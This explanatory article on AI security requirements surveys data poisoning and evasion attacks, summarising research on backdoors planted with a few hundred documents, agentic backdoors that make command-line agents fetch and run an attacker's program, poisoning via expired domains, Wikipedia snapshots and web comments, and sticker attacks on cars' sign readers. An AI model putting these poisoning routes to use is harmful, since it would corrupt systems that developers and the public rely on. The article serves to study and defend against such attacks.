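# Security requirements for AI systems: resisting data poisoning and infrastructure attacks, and shutting down and restarting safely

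## What does it mean to require security of an AI system?

An AI system is secure to the extent that it keeps working as its operators intend while someone is trying to make it do otherwise. An attacker might add false examples to the data the system learns from, tamper with the input it receives in use, replace the file that holds what it has learned, or cut the power to the building it runs in. Governments and standards bodies have begun to write down what they expect of AI systems under such attacks. They expect systems to keep attackers out, and they also expect an operator who finds an intruder's changes to be able to shut the system down without causing an accident and later restart it in a condition that can be trusted.

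Much of securing an AI system is ordinary computer security, because the system is software on a machine and a stolen password does the same damage there as anywhere else. The difference is that an AI system's behaviour comes from data, so someone who can change the data can change the behaviour without changing any code. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) cites such differences from ordinary software to justify a separate code. Its examples include data poisoning, which is altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, and prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in text that a language model reads and then follows. The code is voluntary and was intended as the basis for EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

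### From data to a running system

At the centre of nearly every current AI system is a model, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Take a model that reads road signs for a car. Developers collect photographs of signs, and people label each one "stop", "speed limit" and so on. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. A program runs a batch of photographs through the model, compares the answers with the labels, and computes a single number, the loss, for how wrong the answers were. Then it works out for each weight which way a small change would lower the loss, and nudges the weight that way:

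new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

After many thousands of rounds, the model reads signs well, including signs that were not in the collection. Poisoning is possible because every photograph contributes to the slope, so anyone who supplies some of the photographs influences the nudges.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. When the developers are satisfied with the test results, they copy the final weights to wherever the system will run. The sign reader runs on a computer in the car, while a large language model runs in a data centre whose servers answer requests over a network. The weights then usually stay fixed until an update, when the developers train the model further on new data and replace the old weights. Many organisations avoid the expense of the initial training by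 downloading a model that somebody else has trained and adjusting it with a smaller dataset of their own. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) divides this process into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, build, training, testing, deployment, results and updates. ETSI considers training the most critical because it sets the system's baseline behaviour.

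An attacker can get in at most of these stages. The training data is highly exposed because developers of large models gather much of it from the open internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also target the labels, since a model trained on a genuine photograph with a false label learns the wrong association. The weights can be altered wherever they are stored or sent, including on a public site that offers models for download, in a company's storage, or in the memory of the machine that runs them. Altering a pre-trained model or its weights before someone else builds on it is called model poisoning. Inputs are exposed too. Anyone who can walk up to a road sign can tamper with what a sign-reading system sees, and a language model that searches the web takes in text from far more people.

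Attackers can also target the infrastructure the model depends on. Training and serving use software libraries, many of them open source, and an attacker who alters one may not need access to the data or the weights. The processors, the power supply and the network are targets too. Cutting the power leaves the car or the control room without an answer, even though it doesn't make the model's answers wrong.

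Writers on AI security often leave this last group out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity, and ETSI likewise covers only the problems specific to machine learning. That division is reasonable for writers, but an operator has to deal with both kinds of attack, because a car that misreads a sign is equally dangerous whether the cause was a poisoned training photograph or a break-in at the server. Recital 76 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act accordingly lists the underlying computing infrastructure alongside training data and trained models as things attackers may exploit.

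### What an attacker can be after

Security specialists classify the possible damage under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality, in ETSI's definition, is the assurance that only authorised people can access information, so a thief who copies the sign reader's weights has breached it. Integrity is "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods", which the system loses if it reads "stop" as "speed limit". Availability is the property of being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". If someone slows the sign reader so much that its answers arrive after the vehicle has passed the junction, it is no longer usefully available.

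Integrity is hard to define for an AI system. For an ordinary file, an engineer can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and compare it with a value on record. If the two match, the file is almost certainly unaltered. A matching checksum shows much less about a model. If the training data included poisoned photographs, the weights on the server are exactly those that training produced, so the checksum matches, but the model is still wrong in the way the attacker chose. An attacker who alters a road sign changes no stored data at all. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by behaviour, as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the adversary wants. This is the sense of integrity that matters for wrong decisions, but it is harder to check because somebody has to know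 what the right output would have been.

Confidentiality matters less for preventing wrong decisions and shutting down safely. Copying a model's weights does not change its decisions or stop it from running. But an attacker can use the copy to prepare a later attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that access to the data, code or parameters may be crucial for the stronger attacks, even when the attacker cannot modify any of them.

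Integrity and availability can also conflict. An operator who switches off a system because its outputs look suspect gives up availability to protect integrity. An attacker who learns what triggers the shutdown can then use it to stop the system at will.

Vassilev and colleagues organize their taxonomy mainly by the attacker's goal and treat predictive AI (models that classify or estimate, like the sign reader) separately from generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images).

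| Type of violation | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, model poisoning, evasion, black-box evasion | Data poisoning, targeted and backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
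| Privacy | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Data extraction, training data attacks, membership inference, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
| Misuse | None listed | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

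Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker can manipulate the training examples but not their labels. Evasion is changing an input at the time of use so that an unaltered model gives a wrong output, and in the black-box version the attacker can see only the model's answers. Energy-latency attacks are queries that use up computing time and electricity. "Privacy" here covers the confidentiality of the model as well as of people in the training data, and "misuse" includes getting round developers' protections against harmful uses. The last row is a little odd because the supply chain is a route for attacks rather than an aim. "Model poisoning" is also broader in this taxonomy than in the definition above, since it includes false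 updates sent in federated learning, where many parties train one model jointly and a server combines their contributions.

Prompt injection appears in four of the five generative rows. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, text, so an attacker who inserts an instruction can use it for almost any purpose.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and also by what the attacker can control, which may include the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs in use. Some attackers can only send queries and read the replies. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to plant a trigger in the training data and present it again in a later input. No other class in the taxonomy requires control of both, although an attacker who controls the training code can insert a backdoor that way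 instead. They also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

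A security claim that leaves out these details is too vague to have a definite meaning. For example, "resistant to poisoning" could mean resistant to someone who controls ten in every million training photographs, or to someone who controls one in ten.

### Security and safety

Security concerns failures that someone intends, while safety concerns harm from any cause. Many languages use one word for both, and English-language AI policy also blurs the distinction, but security and safety require different engineering.

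A car's sign-reading model shows how a security failure can become a safety failure. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers mistook them for speed limit signs. Vassilev and colleagues cite this case along with self-driving cars that swerved into oncoming lanes. Suppose an altered stop sign stands at a junction. The camera works, the weights are intact, and the software has no bug that a programmer would recognise, but the model's output is "speed limit". The car's route planner acts on this output and does not brake. This is a security failure, and it becomes a safety failure if somebody is crossing. Whether the car hits them depends largely on things other than the model, such as a map that records the stop sign, a radar that detects crossing traffic, or a driver who is paying attention.

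Snow on the sign could cause the same accident without an attacker. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Recital 76 covers malicious third parties, while Recital 75, on robustness, covers errors, faults and unexpected situations.

Intent also matters for redundancy, which may work well against random failures but do very little against an attacker. Suppose each of two cameras misreads a sign once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons. Both will then misread the same sign about once in a million times, and a designer may reasonably rely on that figure. But if both cameras feed the same model, an attacker can fool both with one altered sign and choose the junction where it happens.

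A secure response can be unsafe. Disconnecting a compromised machine is a natural first move in an office, but in a car at motorway speed it could kill someone. The operator therefore needs a safe state to move the system to, meaning a condition in which the whole system, including its machinery, causes no unacceptable harm.

### Three forms of requirement

A requirement is a statement about a system, or about the people who build and run it, that somebody can check and find met or unmet. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published in April 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, contains seven requirements, among them human oversight, transparency and accountability. The requirement on technical robustness and safety covers resilience to attack and security, together with a fallback plan. In the Commission's summary, AI systems should be "resilient and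 secure", with "a fall back plan in case something goes wrong".

The European Commission endorsed the seven requirements the same day. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more explicit about the attacker, saying that systems should withstand both overt attacks and "more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms themselves". It adds that developers should minimize unintended consequences and make them reversible where possible. None of this was binding. The Commission also wanted stricter requirements where the stakes were higher, and contrasted a system that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer.

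These texts mix different kinds of demands. Resilience is a property the system should have. To make it checkable, someone has to specify what an attacker can do and how well the system must still perform. For example, the sign reader must give the right answer for 99 per cent of test signs even when an attacker can cover up to a twentieth of each sign's surface. (These figures are invented. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so heavily on the use.) A tester can then try to make the system fall short of the requirement. If the tester fails, that is evidence that the system meets it, but only for the attacks the tester thought of.

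For data, the Commission sets out a process to follow. Developers should test and document their processes and data sets at each step, from planning through training and testing to deployment, and the same should apply to systems that an organisation acquires from elsewhere. An auditor can use the records to check that people did this work, which is useful, but a carefully documented data set can still be poisoned.

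A fallback plan is a capability that has to be ready before it is needed. The EU AI Act's recital on robustness gives the example of mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. Accuracy scores and records don't show whether such a mechanism works, so someone has to test it by triggering it, preferably before an attack.

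Cryptographers can formally prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable information-theoretic proofs, and impossibility results have begun to set limits on what common defences can achieve. Narrower guarantees do exist for particular kinds of change to the data or the input, but developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. This is a good argument for the 2019 pairing of security with a fallback plan, since an operator who cannot rule out a successful attack needs a plan for responding to one. The High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its Guidelines into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, so for the time being developers assessed their own systems.

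## How does poisoned training data make a model decide wrongly?

A model learns from false examples exactly as it learns from true ones, so an attacker can exploit training by supplying false examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three goals for such attacks: making the model worse in general (indiscriminate poisoning), causing errors on a few chosen inputs, and planting a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, the attacker supplies examples that pair a trigger with the answer the attacker wants, and the model learns to connect the two.

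Ordinary tests reveal indiscriminate poisoning because the model's scores fall. Targeted errors and backdoors are much harder to notice, since a test set is unlikely to contain the inputs the attacker chose or the trigger.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker who adds examples to a training set has no say over what the training program does next, and so has to choose them by working out what model they will lead to. Cinà and colleagues treat this as one optimisation problem inside another. In simplified notation:

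choose P so that A(ŵ) is as small as possible,

where ŵ is the w for which L(D ∪ P, w) is smallest

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two together. The model's weights are w, and ŵ is their value at the end of training. L is the training loss, and A is the attacker's loss, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The developer solves the lower problem by training the model as usual. The attacker works on the upper problem and controls only P.

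A depends on the attacker's aim. For indiscriminate poisoning, A is the negative of the model's error on ordinary inputs, so a lower A means a larger error. For targeted poisoning, A measures how far the model's answers to the chosen inputs are from the wrong answers the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it measures the same thing on inputs that contain the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden adds the error on ordinary inputs to A, so that the model still does well in tests.

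An alarm system is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it learns from 900 normal readings with a mean of 50 and 100 alarm readings with a mean of 90, and sets its threshold halfway between the two means, at 70. An attacker adds 20 false readings of 150, all labelled "alarm". The alarm mean becomes

(100 × 90 + 20 × 150) / 120 = 100

and the threshold moves to (50 + 100) / 2 = 75. A reading of 72, which used to set off the alarm, now passes as normal. The "weights" here are the two means, and the inner problem is just averaging.

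A limit on P forces the attacker to add more false readings. To hide a reading of 72, the attacker needs eight false readings of 150, or 26 if the software rejects anything above 110. Someone able to delete data could instead raise the alarm mean by removing the lowest alarm readings. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion.

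For a neural network there is no such formula, so the attacker would have to retrain the model to see the effect of each candidate P. Attackers who cannot see inside the target usually work on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the target, which Cinà and colleagues say it often does. In the language-model experiments below, the researchers mostly skipped the optimisation and wrote documents that show or describe the behaviour they wanted, and this was enough.

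### How much poison a backdoor takes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to supply far more text to make up, say, 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch. This was the largest experiment of its kind as of October 2025.

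The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data and ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

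The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

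Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The largest model was no harder to poison, even though it trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a subtler backdoor, which made a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, but they have not tested this.

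They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. The results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. When they taught it the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. Reducing it raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

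Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the German switch faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. The researchers also imitated the training that developers use to correct a model's behaviour, using examples in which the model answers German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and in GPT-3.5-turbo 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent. But the test was easy for the defender, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a real developer wouldn't know what that was.

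### Backdoors that outlast later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues put the whole sequence together. They poisoned only the initial training data, then gave the models the kind of clean post-training that developers use. The finished models were agents that issue commands for a computer to execute. When the agent sees the trigger, it is meant to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor stays useful long after training.

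The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. In post-training, the models first imitated good example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised command-line tasks that a program can check.

Poison in the form of sample conversations, with an assistant carrying out the attack, mostly did not survive this. Ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked far better. Hu and colleagues think that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but leaves a mistaken piece of knowledge in place. The kind of trigger mattered as well. The more effective kind was ordinary text that turns up naturally on the target's machines, and the less effective was a rare string that the attacker has to slip into something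 the agent reads. With prose poison, the attack success rates after all three stages were:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

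The headline figure of about 92 per cent is therefore for the better trigger and allows 32 tries at each request. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attacker who wants to get into any machine, but 50.9 per cent is the relevant figure for one who gets a single chance. The rare trigger also works much more often on some requests than on others. If every try had the same 1.8 per cent chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed about 44 per cent of the time, but the measured figure is 10.5 per cent.

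The attack succeeded more often on larger models in every configuration, although success rates varied a lot between the three training runs at each size. With the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24 to 84 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and from 88 to 97 per cent at 4 billion.

Ordinary capability tests would give a buyer no reason to suspect any of this. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent across five standard benchmarks after initial training, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. After post-training they did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks, and they never issued the attacker's command on those test prompts.

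The attack weakened sharply with less poison. Hu and colleagues tested this only on models with 4 billion parameters and with the rare trigger, using one training run for each rate. The share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries fell from 20 per cent at the full rate to 0.8 per cent at a tenth of it. At 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data, it was 1.4 per cent. The difference between the last two figures is probably noise, but the clean models never produced the command.

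Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. Their poison had no trigger and made models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent poison, models of every size preferred the attacker's company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that increase and the largest kept 2.6. The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the form of the poison and the later training, so it is hard to know which of these reversed the trend.

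### False medical claims

Poison without a trigger can still be dangerous if people rely on the model's answers. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues described adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

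*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. The effect is modest, but the poisoned models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores could not have detected the poisoning. Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, but almost one in five of the answers it flagged were harmless.

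This attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the three aims because it affects a whole subject, which is more than a few chosen inputs but much less than everything the model does.

### Does the number or the percentage matter?

The alarm example suggests when each should matter. More clean data helps only if it affects the same quantity as the poison, which here is the alarm mean. Suppose the operator collects another 9,000 normal readings with the same mean of 50. The poisoned share of the data falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but the threshold stays at 75 because normal readings don't affect the alarm mean. If the operator instead collects another 900 genuine alarm readings with a mean of 90, the threshold drops to about 70.6, and a reading of 72 sets off the alarm again.

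A backdoor with a rare trigger is like the first case because the trigger does not occur in clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicts it. This would explain why Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Another possible factor they mention is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

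Graf and colleagues studied a different kind of attack, and a rough check of their figures also shows that the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than the percentage does. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means more poisoned tokens for a larger model. At a rate of 0.001 per cent, before fine-tuning, the preference shifted by 3.0 points in the 65-million-parameter model and by 11.1 points in the 709-million-parameter one, which trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens. When the rate for the smaller model was 0.01 per cent, it trained on a similar number, about 260,000, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points.

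General degradation looks different. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much the perplexity of language models on clean text rises when part of the training text is corrupt. The relative rise Δ roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that they fitted to the results. The fitted values changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising. If the best weights shift smoothly as poison is added, a small share ε moves them by an amount proportional to ε. Near the optimum, error grows with the square of the distance, so a should be 2.

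Halder and colleagues exactly solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, and showed that the exponent a can then be a fraction. In this model, a number q describes how quickly extreme values become rare. If the dataset grows in step with the model, a is q/(q + 2), and if data is plentiful relative to the model, a is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, a is 2/3 in the first case and 3/2 in the second, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage about fivefold and thirtyfold, respectively. In both cases the damage depends on the poisoned share, however large the dataset is, which makes sense because this kind of poison competes with all the clean data. It is still a hypothesis that the simplified model explains real language models.

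The percentage of poisoned data can matter for hidden attacks too, as researchers found with one called Phantom Transfer. Hu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the percentage from that of the number of poisoned examples, because they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so changing one also changed the other.

A tiny percentage of poisoned data should not reassure anyone writing a security requirement. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, one poisoned token in ten million amounts to 2 million tokens, nearly five times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed in the 13-billion-parameter model.

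It is less clear what these experiments imply for the largest models in use, which have far more than 13 billion parameters and train on far more data. The number of documents needed stayed level as the models grew about twentyfold, and there is no obvious reason for it to rise in larger models. So it is reasonable to expect that a few hundred documents could plant a simple backdoor during the initial training of a much larger model. Whether the backdoor would still work in the finished product is uncertain. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did, and they expect the problem to be at least as bad at full scale, but they used much more poisoned data and tested models of no more than 4 billion parameters. Neither group planted a complex behaviour, such as writing subtly flawed code to suit each project, which may take more examples.

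### How poison gets into training data

Most of these experiments start with a dataset that is already poisoned. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could poison one.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the pictures again. When the owner of a listed web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. For 60 dollars, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They bought some of the domains without serving any poisoned images, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, replacing 1,000 images in a dataset of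 about 400 million caused the trained model to misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

Their other method used Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot schedule was predictable, so an attacker could edit a page just before the snapshot reached it. The edit would remain in the snapshot even after an editor removed it from the site.

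Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The publisher of an image dataset can include a checksum for each picture, and Wikipedia can randomise the order of its snapshots or hold back recent edits. After Carlini and colleagues recommended checksums, publishers added them to six of the ten datasets originally examined. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had none.

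Graf and colleagues have since studied a route that does not depend on any particular dataset, which is to post comments on ordinary web pages. They simulated this on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and estimated the chance that the text survives each step:

- About 3.4 per cent of the pages had a comment section.
- When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived.
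- About 5.5 per cent of what remained got through the filters that developers use to remove poor or foreign-language text.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is based on one set of filters, and real websites may block automated comments in ways the researchers couldn't see. Advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the text that such crawlers collect.

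Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of false claims. So rewriting would probably remove the gibberish poison behind the 250-document figure, but plain statements like those Hu and colleagues used might survive.

Fine-tuning data is smaller and more carefully selected, but developers often buy it from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical such an attack is. An attacker can also bypass the training data by offering a poisoned checkpoint for download, or by planting text in the sources that a finished model searches.

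### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In most known cases, people misled systems that learned openly from the public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was designed to learn from conversations with users, picked up offensive statements from them in 2016. Cinà and colleagues report that the same happened to Chinese and Korean chatbots. They also describe a group of extremists who uploaded pictures of ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. These incidents show that people will poison a system when it is easy, but none involved a hidden backdoor, and the results were obvious.

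Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In the larger dataset, they checked a few thousand domains, including those with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

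That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hu and colleagues found that a successful backdoor leaves test scores unchanged. The trigger also may not have appeared yet, and few outsiders can inspect the training data of commercial models.

Propaganda is easier to observe because the people spreading it want others to see the results. Researchers have studied networks of propaganda sites that have few human readers but publish huge numbers of articles, apparently so that AI crawlers will collect them. A chatbot that repeats a false story from one of these sites may not have learned it from training data, though, because many chatbots search the web before they answer.

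## How can manipulated input mislead a model that was trained well?

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false story even if its training data was clean, and a sticker on a stop sign can mislead a sign reader that learned from perfectly good photographs. In both cases the attacker leaves the weights alone and manipulates the input. With images or sensor readings, this is evasion, and the attacker looks for a small change that makes the model as wrong as possible:

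choose δ so that L(f(x + δ), y) is as large as possible,

with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The function f is the trained model, y is the right answer, and L is the loss, the same measure of error that training uses. The limit ε keeps the change small. An attacker using a sticker is limited instead by the area it can cover. Both attackers have a simpler problem than a poisoner, because the weights are already fixed and they don't have to predict the result of training.

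### Why small changes can have a large effect

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number (a feature) by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it answers "stop" when the score is above zero. An attacker can lower every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raise every feature that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score down. If there are n features and the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by

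n × m × ε

With 1,000 features, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 in each feature, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. A sign that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer labels it "stop". If the features are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each has changed by less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, too little for anyone to see.

Random noise of the same size would move the score far less, typically by about 0.03, because most of the increases and decreases would cancel out. So a model that copes well with dirt, rain or a poor camera may still fail against an attacker, and tests with random disturbances are weak evidence that a model can resist evasion.

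Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent on altered digits that people could still read easily. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which weakens that argument. The arithmetic still shows why inputs with many features are risky, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

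Someone attacking a neural network computes how the loss changes with each input number, much as a training program does for each weight. This requires the network's weights. Without them, the attacker has to use a substitute model, as a poisoner does, and the resulting change to the input may not work on the target.

### Road signs and commercial cars

An attacker needs access to the data inside a car to change pixels directly, but can alter a road sign with access only to the sign. The altered pattern must then mislead the model after printing, from many distances and angles, and in whatever light there is. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car.

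Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They tested four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the 15 best-selling car brands in the US. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from an AI model. Because carmakers keep their AI models secret, the researchers computed the sticker patterns for each attack separately on two publicly available ones. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

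The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, which tested transfer mainly between academic models. The rates in those papers were also a poor guide to which attack would work best. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9 per cent reliably hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car. Errors in recreating the attacks are an unlikely explanation, since the recreated versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

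Wang and colleagues think a major reason is that the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are k such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chances of success are

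hiding a real sign: p^k

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5 and k = 5, this gives 3 per cent for hiding and 97 per cent for a false sign. Researchers had usually averaged over single camera frames, which would give 50 per cent for both. When Wang and colleagues applied their formula to a published hiding attack, its success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even though the attacker in that test knew everything about the model. The true difference may be smaller, because successive frames look alike, so an attack that works on one will often work on the next.

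Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it also resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial systems to find out more.

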